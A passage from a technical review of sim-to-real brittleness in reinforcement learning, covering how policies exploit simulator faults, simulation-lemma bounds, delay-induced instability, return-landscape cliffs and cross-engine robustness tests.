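The half-cheetah is a less clear case. In *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Rajan and colleagues (2021) used automatic search to tune programs that learn a model of the dynamics and plan with it. Such programs often have tens of settings. One tuned agent planned with its learned model but broke MuJoCo itself, the simulator in which the researchers measured its return. Nathan Lambert, one of the researchers, discusses this as simulator exploitation in Interconnects' *Setting ourselves up for exploitation*. He includes a video of the motion but doesn't trace it to a particular fault.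 The case suggests that automatic tuning can make exploitation more likely, since it adds a second search for high simulated return on top of training.

### Idealised control

The hide-and-seek players could apply a force to themselves whether or not they were touching the ground. The seekers used this to climb onto a box and "surf" it to the hiders' shelter. A real robot could not do this because it has to push against something.

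Simulated motors often carry out commands immediately and exactly, whereas real ones respond late and imprecisely. *Unlocking the Potential of Simulators* (Antonova and Cruciani, 2017) describes how this can affect a policy. In its pivoting task, a robot holds a tool loosely between two fingers and has to turn it to a chosen angle by swinging its arm and adjusting its grip. The robot is a Baxter, a fairly cheap model that trades speed and precision for safety.

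Policies trained in V-REP, a general-purpose simulator with a reputation for accuracy, failed completely on the Baxter robot, swinging the tool in random directions and dropping it. Antonova and Cruciani blame V-REP's near-instantaneous, precise control. They wrote a much simpler simulator, with equations for two rigid links and basic friction, and added up to 10 per cent random delay to the arm and finger actions and 10 per cent noise to the friction. A TRPO policy trained in this simulator succeeded in about 93 per cent of 30 trials with one tool. With a second tool, whose friction they had not measured, it succeeded in about 83 per cent.

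Idealised control is a plausible cause, because a delay can destabilise a controller that works well without one. But the two simulators also differed in their physics and friction noise, and any of these differences could have contributed. Adding only the delay to V-REP would have isolated its effect. The ninety-degree controller that Jakobi and colleagues evolved is better evidence for this kind of exploit, because its route visibly depended on turning by exactly the same angle every time.

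Language-model agents face a similar problem with simulated software tools. In *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that agents trained with tools that always answer immediately may cope badly with timeouts and incomplete replies. The error rates they cite, however, come from changing the language of the instructions. With Chinese instead of English, GPT-5's error rate in tool calls rose from 13.5 to 28.5 per cent and that of Qwen3-Next-80B from 5.5 to 46.5 per cent. The models often understood the request but filled in values in the user's language where the tool required English. These results show models failing under unfamiliar conditions, but not that they had learned to exploit a flaw in a simulated tool or user.

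### Errors of learned simulators

A learned simulator has no equations of motion to rely on in situations its data don't cover, and training can lead a policy into those situations. Ha and Schmidhuber demonstrated this with the video game Doom in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), which also circulated in expanded form as *World Models* (2018). The player has to dodge fireballs from monsters across a room, and the return is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100. They recorded games played at random, trained a neural network on the recordings to predict the next compressed frame and whether the player would die, and then trained a controller entirely inside this model.

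In early runs, the controller found ways of moving that kept the monsters from firing. If a fireball began to form anyway, the controller moved in a way that extinguished it. Moving has neither effect in the real game. The controller also received the model's internal memory as input, which may have made such tricks easier to find. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this access to seeing all the hidden variables of a game engine.

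A setting called the temperature controls how random the model's predictions are. Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at several temperatures and tested each in the real game:

| Temperature | Steps survived in the model | Steps survived in the real game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A random policy survives 210 steps in the real game, slightly more than the controller that scored best in the model. At that controller's temperature of 0.10, where the gap between model and real scores is largest, the monsters in the model failed to shoot whatever the controller did, so it could survive without finding a trick or learning to dodge. Extinguishing fireballs is a better example of exploitation because the return depends on moving in a particular way. Testing a random policy inside the model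 at each temperature would have helped to separate these two effects, but Ha and Schmidhuber don't report such a score.

The simulator was a deep network, but the controller that exploited it was a single linear layer with 1,088 parameters. A policy therefore doesn't have to be a deep network to exploit a simulator.

The failure in *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (Kieto, 2026) was harder to notice. Kieto trained policies for a game in which two teams of five heroes fight over towers. The policies trained only in a learned simulator, in episodes of 1,400 steps, and were then tested in the real game against a fixed opponent. In two runs, the policy reached a win rate of about half in its 60 real test games from the stronger side of the map, but four to six updates later it won at most eight. This happened repeatedly, and Kieto had to reset the two runs a total of nine times.

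Nothing measured inside the simulator gave a clear warning. During the collapse, simulated reward had a correlation of only 0.23 with real wins. Kills and deaths in the real game fell along with wins because the policy was learning to stop fighting. Kieto attributes this to the simulator giving too much experience for safe play while the reward penalised deaths, which made avoiding fights seem the better strategy. In a separate comparison, removing the death penalty delayed the collapse by about ten updates. This fits the explanation, but Kieto ran each variant only once, and the penalty was part of the reward rather than an error in the dynamics.

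The simulator predicted about the right number of fallen towers on the games it was fitted to, but 1.79 times the real number on games played by the final policy. Kieto then trained from the same starting policy, with the same method, in this simulator and in one refitted to the final policy's games. Training in the original simulator gave a real win rate of 49.0 per cent and training in the refitted one gave 58.2 per cent, a difference of 9.2 points (95 per cent confidence interval 3.5 to 14.7). The simulator's errors did reduce the real win rate, but refitting changed many of them at once, so the comparison doesn't show which ones were responsible.

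Some robotics researchers now train policies inside video world models, which generate the images a camera would record after each action. *WoVR* (2026) gives an example in which the model shows a successful grasp but the real attempt fails. *World-VLA-Loop* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports that such models follow a robot's actions imprecisely, particularly when an attempt narrowly fails. Errors on near misses are especially harmful because a policy that earns full reward for one gets no additional reward for a better grip. *WoVR* also points out that training shifts the policy's actions away from those whose results the model has learned to predict. *HaWMPO* (2026) responds by giving less weight to generated episodes that look unreliable.

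These examples show that the models make errors a policy could exploit. To test whether a policy does exploit them, one could measure the proportion of successes in the model that fail on the robot, before and after training. If the proportion rises, training has favoured false successes. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports a related check on a swing-up task with the two-link pendulum. Predicted and actual returns differed little over three training runs with ten test episodes each, so the policy probably wasn't exploiting its model. The method plans only a short way ahead and replans at every step, which leaves errors little time to build up.

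### Telling a shortcut from mistuning

If a simulated robot walks up a wall, the cause is obvious. If a real robot falls over, the policy may have relied on a fault in the simulator, or training may have tuned it to a mass that was slightly wrong. A researcher who suspects a particular fault can keep the trained policy fixed and change the simulator in two separate ways:

| Change to the simulator | Result if the policy relies on the fault | Result if it is tuned to wrong parameters |
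| --- | --- | --- |
| Remove the fault, keep the parameters | Return collapses | Return barely changes |
| Correct the parameters, keep the fault | Return barely changes | Return collapses |

A policy with both problems would fail both tests. The experiment also needs a second policy, trained without the fault, because removing the fault might make the task harder for any policy. If the second policy does well in the repaired simulator, the task is still feasible, and the first policy failed there because it depended on the fault. If the second policy also does better on the robot, that dependence explains at least part of the original failure. Delay is hard to classify because a delay of zero is both an idealisation and a wrong parameter value.

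Few studies have run a test like this. Hausknecht and Stone came close. They evolved some networks in games with randomness and others in games without it, then compared them in both kinds of game. Sims repaired the simulator and evolved new creatures, which shows that the tricks depended on the faults but doesn't measure how much of the old creatures' scores came from those faults.

Kieto states that the decisive experiment has not yet been run. It would make stuns and deaths in the simulator more realistic, or remove stuns from the real game, and check whether the policy's style of play changed. For now, the evidence is that the policy's habits resemble the simulator's errors. Heroes died 0.42 times as often in the simulator as in the real game, and the policy was reckless, with 3.3 deaths for every kill. But although the simulator also produced twice as many ability casts as the real game,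 the policy used abilities at a normal rate.

Some general claims go further than this evidence supports. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* asserts that controllers optimised in simulation "routinely exploit discrepancies with real-world physics", and cites two papers. One is the study by Jakobi and colleagues, whose clearest example is a single controller.

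## How a small change in dynamics becomes a large loss

A small error in a simulator barely changes the outcome of a single step. But an episode has hundreds of steps, and each starts where the previous one ended, so an early difference can affect every later step.

### How errors accumulate

The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, bounds how much a policy's expected return can differ between two sets of dynamics. Lobel and Parr (2024) derived the tightest possible version in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*.

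Suppose that every reward lies between 0 and 1 and that γ = 0.99, so the highest possible return is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Suppose also that, for every state and action, the two sets of dynamics differ only in how they assign a share δ = 0.01 of the probability over next states.

Now run the same policy under both dynamics at once, starting from the same state, and link the random draws so that the two copies make the same transition as often as possible. This is a coupling. At each step, two copies that are still together stay together with probability at least 1 − δ, so they are together after t steps with probability at least (1 − δ)ᵗ. Until they separate they earn the same rewards, and afterwards their rewards differ by at most 1 per step. The expected difference at step t is therefore at most 1 − (1 − δ)ᵗ, and the discounted sum gives

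|J − J′| ≤ Σ γᵗ [1 − (1 − δ)ᵗ] = 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − δ))

With the numbers above, this is 100 − 50.25 = 49.75. The classic lemma in effect replaces 1 − (1 − δ)ᵗ with tδ, which gives γδ/(1 − γ)² = 99. This overestimates the difference because tδ exceeds 1, the maximum possible probability, after 100 steps.

| Chance per step that the transitions differ | Classic bound | Coupling bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
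| 0.1% | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 1% | 99 | 49.8 |
| 10% | 990 | 90.8 |

A shorter horizon makes the possible loss much smaller. At γ = 0.9, the highest possible return is 10, and a 1 per cent chance of differing transitions can change the return by at most 0.83, which is 8 per cent of the maximum instead of 50 per cent.

These bounds compare the return of one policy under two sets of dynamics. Lobel and Parr show that the gap between the trained policy and the best policy on the target is at most twice the bound, or 99.5 here, because the simulator may underestimate the best policy's return and overestimate the trained policy's, each by up to the bound.

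The following example comes close to that limit. A robot chooses between two jobs at the start. On the target, job A pays 1 per step forever and job B pays 0.02 per step. The simulator wrongly gives job A a 1 per cent chance per step of permanently ceasing to pay, and job B the same chance of permanently starting to pay 1 per step. The simulated returns are 50.3 for A and 50.8 for B, so training selects B. On the target, B earns 2, while A would have earned 100.

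### Why the bound does not predict brittleness

The worst case requires mistakes from which the robot never recovers. Lobel and Parr show that their bound is tight using an example with two states, one that gives a reward of 1 per step and one that gives none. Under one set of dynamics, the system stays in the rewarded state forever. Under the other, it moves to the unrewarded state with probability δ per step and never returns. If the system had a 10 per cent chance per step of returning, the loss would be about 8 instead of 50.

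The bound also treats all differences between next states the same, however small they are. In a simulator without random transitions, adding one gram to a robot's torso changes the next state very slightly at almost every step. The two copies then separate immediately, δ is 1, and the bound allows a loss of 99 out of 100, the same as it would for an extra kilogram. A policy with good feedback might lose almost nothing in either case.

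The lemma also requires the error to be small for every state and action. Developers usually measure a learned simulator's average accuracy on recorded data, which is a weaker condition. Dann and colleagues point out that a model with 99 per cent average accuracy can still get one crucial transition wrong.

### The safe horizon

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* uses Lobel and Parr's bound to work out when large ranking errors are impossible. For this purpose it relaxes its definition of exploitability, and counts a reversal only if one policy is better than another by more than ε under one set of dynamics and worse by more than ε under the other. With rewards between 0 and 1, no such reversal can occur if the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is at most

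H(ε, δ) = ½ [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

For a reversal of this size, the two policies' returns must change by more than 2ε in total between the two sets of dynamics, so at least one return must change by more than ε. H is the shortest horizon at which the simulation lemma's bound on that change reaches ε.

For ε = 1, the reward from one perfect step, the formula for the safe horizon simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. A 1 per cent error gives a safe horizon of 11 steps, and a horizon of 100 steps requires an error of about 0.01 per cent. Tolerating reversals of up to 10 extends the horizon at 1 per cent error to 37 steps. If the tolerance is 10 per cent of the maximum return, the safe horizon is about 12 steps at 1 per cent error and 112 steps at 0.1 per cent.

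Eleven steps of the hopper task last less than a tenth of a second. Like the paper's other theorems, this one does not strictly apply to the hopper, but the comparison shows how restrictive the guarantee is. With a longer horizon, some pair of dynamics with that error would produce a reversal, but other pairs may not. In the paper's example, one action keeps the system in a rewarded state and the other has probability δ of leaving it permanently. The second set of dynamics swaps the effects of the two actions.

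An engineer could stay within the safe horizon by lowering γ. The policy would then give little weight to later rewards, even if the user cares about the whole episode.

### A single wrong transition

*PAC Reinforcement Learning with an Imperfect Model* (Jiang, 2018) examines how much a nearly perfect simulator helps a learner that can also practise in the target environment. The simulator may be wrong for only one state-action pair, but the learner does not know which. Jiang proved that no algorithm can guarantee, with probability above two thirds, a policy within ε of the best if the number of real trials grows only polynomially with the number of wrong pairs, the episode length and 1/ε. In the worst case, the number of trials needed still grows with the number of states.

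Jiang illustrates this with a robot on a grid. A reward lies behind a row of obstacles with one open gate, and hitting an obstacle ends the episode. The simulator is correct except that it shows the gate as closed. No policy can reach the reward in this simulator, so training does not teach the learner where to go, and it has to test the obstacles one by one on the target.

The result is about how hard it is to find an error, not how much return a typical trained policy loses. The closed gate is also the opposite of an exploitable flaw, since it makes a good policy fail in the simulator rather than making a bad one succeed. If the simulator had an open gate where the real environment had none, the trained policy would run into the obstacle and the first real trial would reveal the mistake. But if the simulator also lacked the real gate, removing the false one would leave the learner with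 the original useless simulator.

Jiang therefore adds the condition that the best simulated return must remain at least as high as the best true return, no matter which of the simulator's errors are corrected. A learner can then train in the simulator, test the policy, correct the transitions it finds to be wrong, and repeat. The number of trials depends on how many transitions are wrong, not on the total number of states.

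### Feedback that becomes unstable

Whether a small deviation shrinks or grows depends on the policy as well as the dynamics. Consider the system

x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t)

where x is the distance from a desired position and u is the correction. Without a correction, the distance grows by 20 per cent per step. The policy is u(t) = −kx(t), with a single adjustable number k, and the aim is to minimise the sum of x² over time, starting from x = 1.

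In the simulator the correction takes effect immediately, so x(t+1) = (1.2 − k)x(t). Setting k = 1.2 removes the whole deviation in one step and is optimal. With k = 0.5, the deviation shrinks to 70 per cent of its size at each step.

Now suppose that the target has a delay of one step, so the correction depends on the previous position:

x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) − kx(t−1)

Substituting x = zᵗ gives z² − 1.2z + k = 0. For k above 0.36, the two roots are complex numbers of size √k, so x oscillates with an amplitude that is multiplied by √k each step. At k = 1.2 this factor is about 1.095, and the amplitude grows roughly 9,000-fold in 100 steps. The controller keeps reacting to a position from before its last correction took effect, so it overshoots by more each time.

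| k | Factor per step, no delay | Cost, no delay | Factor per step, delay | Cost, delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.2 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.095 | no limit |
| 0.9 | 0.30 | 1.10 | 0.949 | 8.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 1.96 | 0.707 | 3.70 |

With the delay, the system is stable only for k between 0.2 and 1. Raising k from 1.0 to 1.2 lowers the simulated cost by 4 per cent, from 1.04 to 1.00, but makes the delayed system unstable. An optimiser that minimises only the simulated cost would therefore go past 1.0. The best k with the delay is about 0.58, where the simulated cost is 1.62.

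This policy is too simple to memorise anything, and the missing delay is the only exploitable bug in its simulator. It tolerates some changes in dynamics but not others. If there is no delay but the growth factor differs from 1.2, the policy with k = 1.2 remains stable for any factor up to 2.2, while the policy with k = 0.5 fails above 1.5.

### Margins that optimisation can remove

Doyle's 1978 counterexample shows the same conflict between optimality and robustness in a classical controller that has to estimate the state from noisy measurements. Let m be the true strength of the system's response to commands, relative to the strength that the controller assumes. The controller is optimal for m = 1. A necessary condition for stability is

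m < 1 + 1/(df), where f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ)

Here q is the weight the designer gives to accuracy relative to effort, and σ is the strength of the random disturbances. With q = σ = 1, a response about 6 per cent stronger than expected is enough to make the system unstable. At q = σ = 100 the figure is 0.7 per cent, and at 1,000 it is 0.09 per cent. A designer who gives more weight to accuracy therefore gets a smaller stability margin.

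When the controller can observe the full state and acts continuously, the guarantees include a phase margin of 60 degrees as well as the gain margin. The phase margin is the extra lag that the feedback loop can tolerate at the crossover frequency, where the loop stops amplifying signals. Sixty degrees is one sixth of a cycle, so a loop with a crossover frequency of one cycle per second can tolerate a delay of 167 milliseconds, while one at ten cycles per second can tolerate only 17 milliseconds. A policy that reacts faster may earn more reward in a simulator without delay but tolerate less delay on the robot.

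### When small differences keep growing

*Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (Wang, Herbert and Gao, 2023) studies how such growth affects the return. If nearby trajectories separate by a factor of e^λ per step, the difference between them grows like e^(λt), while discounting scales its effect by γᵗ. When λ exceeds −log γ, the difference grows faster than discounting shrinks its effect, and the return may no longer be a smooth function of the starting state or the policy's parameters. At γ = 0.99, this condition is met when the separation grows by slightly more than 1 per cent per step.

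One of their examples amounts to the system above with the controller switched off and a barrier at x = ±1. The cost is |x| per step. A system that starts exactly at zero stays there and incurs no cost. With a growth factor of 1.2 and γ = 0.99, starting one thousandth away from zero gives a total discounted cost of 72 out of a possible 100. Starting one millionth away still gives 49, because the deviation reaches the barrier in only 76 steps. Making the initial error a thousand times smaller reduces the cost by less than a third.

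The loss of smoothness requires an infinite horizon. Wang and colleagues note that the return remains smooth if the episode is finite and the dynamics are differentiable. The return can still be extremely steep over 1,000 steps, and contacts and falls can make it change abruptly.

### Falls and cliffs in the return

In the worst case of the simulation lemma, one slip ends all future reward, as happens in tasks that end when the robot falls. A hopper with a 1 in 10,000 chance of falling at each step completes 952 of its 1,000 steps on average. At 1 in 1,000 it completes 632, and at 1 in 100 it completes 100. The robot may move equally well before the fall in all three cases.

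Even without randomness, the rule for ending an episode can turn a tiny change into a large loss. Suppose an episode ends when the hopper's torso tilts more than 0.2 radians, and a fast gait tilts it by 0.195 radians on every hop. If a heavier torso increases the tilt by 3 per cent, the episode ends on the first hop. A gait that peaked at 0.15 radians would stay within the limit after the same increase. *Accelerated Policy Learning with Parallel Differentiable Simulation* (2022) also identifies early endings as a source of discontinuities in the return as a single network weight changes.

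The return landscape is a policy's return as a function of its weights. In *Cliff Diving*, Sullivan, Terry and colleagues (2022) plotted this landscape for 27 widely used environments and found that sudden large drops, or cliffs, were common in many of them. A2C, a policy-gradient algorithm that does not limit the size of its updates, often stepped off these cliffs during training, while PPO, which limits its updates, avoided the cliffs.

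Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, measured how close trained policies are to such drops in return. They took 600 policies from training runs with the algorithms PPO, TD3 and SAC. They made 1,000 copies of each policy, applied a different single training update to each copy, and measured the return of every updated copy. The policies and the physics were deterministic, and every episode started from the same state, so only the update could change the return.

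For many policies, a single update could reduce the return to less than half its most common value. The frequency of these drops varied widely among policies with similar average returns, and for some policies they happened in roughly 10 per cent of cases. In one comparison of two hopper policies with similar returns, the one that failed often had a faster, curved gait, while the other stayed upright and moved more steadily.

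To see how the failures happened, Rahn and colleagues paired successful and failed episodes from the same neighbourhood of weights. Both episodes usually earned reward at almost the same rate until the failing policy made a sudden misstep. For the two-legged walker, this ended the episode. The half-cheetah got stuck in a position that earned little reward, though it sometimes recovered. They chose policies known to fail, so the pairs don't show how common failures are.

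Stability did not always require a lower return. Two policies from the same training run could differ greatly in stability, yet mixing their weights in any proportion usually gave a working policy. Rahn and colleagues also tried rejecting updates that worsened the lowest returns in the neighbourhood. After 40 training steps, this reduced the frequency of failures more than ordinary TD3 training did.

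In *Moments Matter*, Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026) compared this method with one that needs less computation. They trained PPO to predict the whole distribution of returns and penalised heavy tails, meaning frequent extreme values. The table gives the standard deviation of the return after a single update, averaged over ten training runs.

| Task | PPO | Rejecting updates | Penalising heavy tails |
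| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ant | 106 | 89 | 77 |
| Half-cheetah | 265 | 370 | 413 |
| Hopper | 234 | 207 | 58 |
| Walker | 799 | 643 | 196 |

The penalty reduced the spread by about three quarters for the hopper and the walker, but increased it by more than half for the half-cheetah. Jabs and colleagues suggest that the penalty helps when PPO's predictions of the return track the real variation poorly. The half-cheetah result fits this explanation, because PPO's predictions were best on that task, but one exception among four tasks is weak support for a general rule.

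The training method also affects how much change in the weights a policy can tolerate. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) compared PPO with evolution strategies, which try many randomly altered copies of a network and move its weights towards those that score well. On small control and grid-world tasks, the networks trained with evolution strategies tolerated random weight changes 2.2 to 5.7 times as large, depending on the definition of failure.

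All of these experiments changed the policy and kept the physics fixed. Rahn and colleagues suggest that the same sensitivity could cause failures when a policy moves from a simulator to a robot, but their main experiments do not test this. A connection is plausible because changing the policy's weights changes its actions, which can push the body off its usual path much as a change in the dynamics does. In the one-parameter example without delay, raising k by 0.1 has exactly the same effect as lowering the growth factor from 1.2 to 1.1.

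*Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Lee and Yoon, 2025) provides more direct evidence. In its simulations, policies whose return changed little under small weight changes were also more robust to changes in actions, dynamics and rewards.

A nearly flat cost in the nominal simulator does not protect a policy against every mismatch in dynamics. The simulated cost is almost flat around k = 1.2, at 1.01 for both k = 1.1 and k = 1.3, yet a one-step delay makes all three policies unstable.

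## How much performance is lost when the dynamics change

To measure brittleness directly, researchers keep the policy fixed and change the physics.

### Measuring the loss

The usual procedure is to train a policy π at the nominal setting p₀, freeze it, change one simulator parameter step by step, and plot the average return at each value. The loss at a setting p, as a fraction of the nominal return, is

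L(p) = 1 − J(π, p) / J(π, p₀)

A brittle policy gives a narrow peak around p₀ and a robust one gives a plateau.

Everything that training adjusts must be frozen during the test, including the running averages that many programs use to rescale observations. If those averages keep updating, the policy is still adapting, which can distort the curve. Measuring the fraction of performance kept from a return of zero can also distort it. A hopper earns about 1,000 points just for staying upright, so a policy with a nominal return of 3,300 could lose its whole gait and still appear to keep 30 per cent of its performance.

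Tests that change one parameter at a time can miss failures that occur only when several parameters change together. A policy might cope with a heavy torso or with a slippery floor but not with both. The number of combinations to test grows quickly, since four parameters with ten values each give 10,000 settings.

Results also vary randomly because episodes start in different states and training itself is random. Running more episodes averages out only the variation from starting states. Two training runs can produce different gaits with different weaknesses, so a fair test of an algorithm needs several trained policies.

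### Hoppers trained at a single mass

Rajeswaran and colleagues used TRPO to train three hoppers, at torso masses of 3, 6 and 9, and tested each over a range of masses. Each hopper became unstable away from its training mass and fell when it tried to move forward.

A second experiment measured the loss by training a hopper policy at mass 6, with friction, damping and armature also at their central values, and testing it across a grid of settings of these parameters.

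| Percentile of the test results | Return |
| --- | --- |
| 10th | 414 |
| 25th | 646 |
| 50th | 1,323 |
| 75th | 3,088 |
| 90th | 3,272 |

At least a quarter but fewer than half of the results were above 2,500, which roughly indicates a full episode without a fall. The good runs earned about 3.3 points per step. At that rate, the median result corresponds to a fall after about 400 of the 1,000 steps, or three seconds, and the 10th percentile to a fall after one second. The average of 1,710 obscures this split between hoppers that kept going and those that fell early.

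Some of these changes are large. In this study, the torso mass ranged from 3 to 9, 50 per cent either side of the nominal value, and the damping ranged from 1 to 4 around a nominal 2.5. The claim that even slightly different masses cause falls is based on the single-mass curves.

### A harder target or a brittle policy

A policy's return can drop because the new dynamics make the task harder, even if the policy isn't brittle. For example, if the torso is too heavy for the motors, every policy will hop slowly. Researchers can control for this by training a second policy on the target dynamics, with the same algorithm, network and amount of training, and comparing the two policies there.

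Let S be the nominal simulator and T the target, and let π_S and π_T be the policies trained on each. The drop in return then splits into two parts:

J(π_S, S) − J(π_S, T) = [J(π_S, S) − J(π_T, T)] + [J(π_T, T) − J(π_S, T)]

The first bracketed term measures how much harder the target is than the training simulator. The second measures the return lost by training in that simulator instead of on the target, and only this loss is evidence of brittleness. Suppose a hopper policy earns 3,300 in its training simulator and 1,300 on the target, while a policy trained on the target earns 2,000 there. Of the 2,000 points lost, 1,300 come from the harder target (3,300 − 2,000) and 700 from the mismatch (2,000 − 1,300).

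The single-mass hoppers largely pass this check, because Rajeswaran and colleagues trained policies at the low and high masses too. One policy trained on a range of masses also succeeded at almost every mass they tested. The heavier and lighter hoppers could therefore hop, so the policies caused the failures.

If training on the target happens to go badly, J(π_T, T) comes out too low and hides some of the brittleness, so the control also needs several runs. A large second bracket doesn't mean that a single policy could have avoided the loss. In the catapult example, no fixed spring setting was best on both planets.

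Training from scratch on a physical robot is usually impractical, so the nearest substitute is a policy trained in a more accurate simulator.

### Noise and shifted parameters

Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019) ran a broader set of tests on five MuJoCo tasks in *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 12 policies for each combination of task and method and tested each policy for 20 episodes. Some tests added noise to the observations or the actions. Others drew new physical parameters from a normal distribution centred on the training values, either at every time step or once per episode. The table gives the average returns of PPO policies on Walker2d, a two-legged walker for which they varied mass, friction, gravity and wind.

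| What changed in the test | Strength 0 | Strength 0.2 | Strength 0.4 | Loss at 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noise on observations | 3,724 | 2,522 | 938 | 75% |
| Noise on actions | 3,679 | 2,096 | 920 | 75% |
| New parameters every step | 3,756 | 3,134 | 2,529 | 33% |
| New parameters every episode | 3,725 | 3,229 | 2,462 | 34% |

The rows have no common unit, so they don't show that walkers tolerate changes in physics better than they tolerate noise. The last two rows are also averages, which understate the loss from large changes. About two thirds of the draws from a normal distribution lie within one standard deviation of its centre, so many test episodes used physics close to the training values. An average loss of 34 per cent could mean a modest loss in every episode, or almost no loss in most episodes and early falls in the rest. Zhao and colleagues measured how the return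 varied with individual parameters and found that it dropped quickly away from the training values, and faster for mass than for wind.

To compare methods with a single number, they used the area under the curve (AUC) of return against the strength of the change:

AUC = Δσ · [J(σ₁) + J(σ₂) + … + J(σ_N)]

where J(σ) is the average test return at strength σ and Δσ is the spacing between strengths. The AUC rewards a high starting point as well as a flat curve. A policy that earns 4,000, 2,000 and 1,000 at three strengths has the same AUC as one that earns 2,500, 2,400 and 2,100, though the first is much more brittle. No algorithm came out as the most robust everywhere. With new parameters every episode, TRPO beat PPO on the walker (2,648 against 2,114), while PPO beat TRPO on a pendulum balanced on a cart (942 against 676).

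Zhao and colleagues also compared seven variants of PPO to test whether training return is a good guide for choosing a method. Variants with higher training returns usually had lower AUCs. Of the 20 correlations between training return and AUC, one for each combination of task and type of change, 18 were negative.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, particularly for changes in dynamics. With only seven variants, a correlation must exceed about 0.75 in absolute value to be significant at the 5 per cent level. Three of the 20 correlations do, and all three involve noise on the observations or actions. For parameters drawn once per episode, the correlations range from −0.63 to +0.32. A single PPO training run on Walker2d is more suggestive. The training return and the AUC rose together at first, but the AUC later declined as the policy overfitted. This fits the idea that error makes up more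 of the gains late in training.

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is a newer and much broader benchmark, with more than 60 tasks that include walking robots, robot hands and kitchens. Researchers can disturb the observations, rewards, actions or environment. The disturbances can be random, adversarial, or a lasting change to the robot or its surroundings. They can start during training or only in the test, but researchers can measure what happens to a frozen policy only if the disturbance starts in the test.

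Gu and colleagues added noise with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.15 to the observations or actions of PPO policies in the half-cheetah task. Performance fell quickly as the noise grew, and fell most for policies trained without that noise.

Their tests of changed dynamics used a different design. They trained OMPO, an algorithm intended for changing dynamics, on a four-legged "ant" while gravity varied between 9.8 and 19.6 m/s² and wind strength between 0.8 and 1.2. In another test, the hopper's torso and foot changed length during training. In both cases, OMPO did significantly worse than it did without the changes. But gravity averaged 14.7 m/s², one and a half times its value on Earth, which makes running harder for any policy. The policy was also still learning while the physics changed. The result shows that changing dynamics make learning harder, but it is little evidence of how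 brittle a finished policy is.

### Moving a policy between physics engines

A physics engine is the part of a simulator that computes motion and contact. Two engines with the same masses and friction coefficients can still compute different motion because they solve the contact equations differently or use different time-stepping methods. Moving a frozen policy from one engine to another therefore tests how it handles modelling errors that can't be reproduced by changing the mass.

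In *PolySim*, Lei, Zhou and colleagues (2025) did this with the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot. They trained policies in each of three simulators to copy 14 human motions, then tested them in all three and in MuJoCo. They matched friction, motor models, control gains and time steps as closely as they could. An attempt failed if the average position error of the robot's body parts exceeded half a metre at any moment. The table shows the percentage of successful attempts.

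| Trained in | Tested in IsaacGym | Tested in IsaacSim | Tested in Genesis | Tested in MuJoCo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IsaacGym | 100 | 32.1 | 22.9 | 50.0 |
| IsaacSim | 14.3 | 95.7 | 60.0 | 3.6 |
| Genesis | 4.3 | 72.1 | 100 | 12.1 |

For three of the four target simulators, policies trained in the target itself succeeded almost every time, which provides a control. Policies trained in IsaacSim lost 81.4 points when they moved to IsaacGym. Policies trained in IsaacGym scored 100 per cent there, so IsaacGym was no harder, and the mismatch between the simulators accounts for the whole loss.

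None of these policies trained in MuJoCo, so it has no such control. The best policies trained in the other three simulators combined succeeded in MuJoCo 56 per cent of the time, so at least that rate was achievable, but some of the motions may have been harder there for any policy.

Success rates can make a loss of performance look more abrupt than it is, because a brief lapse is enough to fail an attempt but may barely affect the average error. When the IsaacSim policies were run in MuJoCo, their success rate fell from 95.7 to 3.6 per cent, while their average position error rose from 121 to 175 millimetres.

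Other tests on the same robot found little loss. *UniLab* (2026) trained policies in MotrixSim and in MuJoCoUni, a simulator built on MuJoCo, and tested each policy in the other simulator. It trained one policy per task in each simulator and ran 100 episodes for each combination. Return fell by less than 1 per cent for walking and dancing, by 2 to 8 per cent for a shuttle run, and by 4 to 6 per cent for a flip off a wall. The success rate dropped only for the shuttle run, from 100 to 92 per cent in one direction and from 97 to 91 per cent in the other.

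Several things could explain why *UniLab*'s results differ from those of Lei and colleagues. *UniLab* counts an episode as a success if it does not end early, which may be an easier standard. Its tracking tasks also randomize foot friction, whereas Lei and colleagues left out such randomization to isolate the effect of the engines. The gap between the two engines may also be larger in one study than in the other.

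The loss also depends on how closely the robot models match, and a mismatch can have a much larger effect than a change of physics engine. *∇Mimic* (2026) moved humanoid policies from NablaEngine to MuJoCo Warp, keeping the robot model and the number of solver steps the same. The scores of the fully trained policies changed by at most 0.001. In a separate test, switching on collisions between the robot's own body parts cut the score of a policy trained with another method, InstantTrack, from 0.87 to 0.75. Without these collisions, an arm can pass through a leg, so a policy can use movements that no real robot can make.

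A policy can fail in a second simulator even when the parameters match, because a value that is harmless in one engine can cause instability in another. *SKooP* (2026) trained a policy for a legged robot in Isaac Gym, which by default sets the rotational inertia of the motors to zero. The policy failed in MuJoCo when the inertia was zero there too. With an inertia of 0.005 kg·m², none of the summarised test runs failed, although the robot followed turning commands less accurately than in Isaac Gym.

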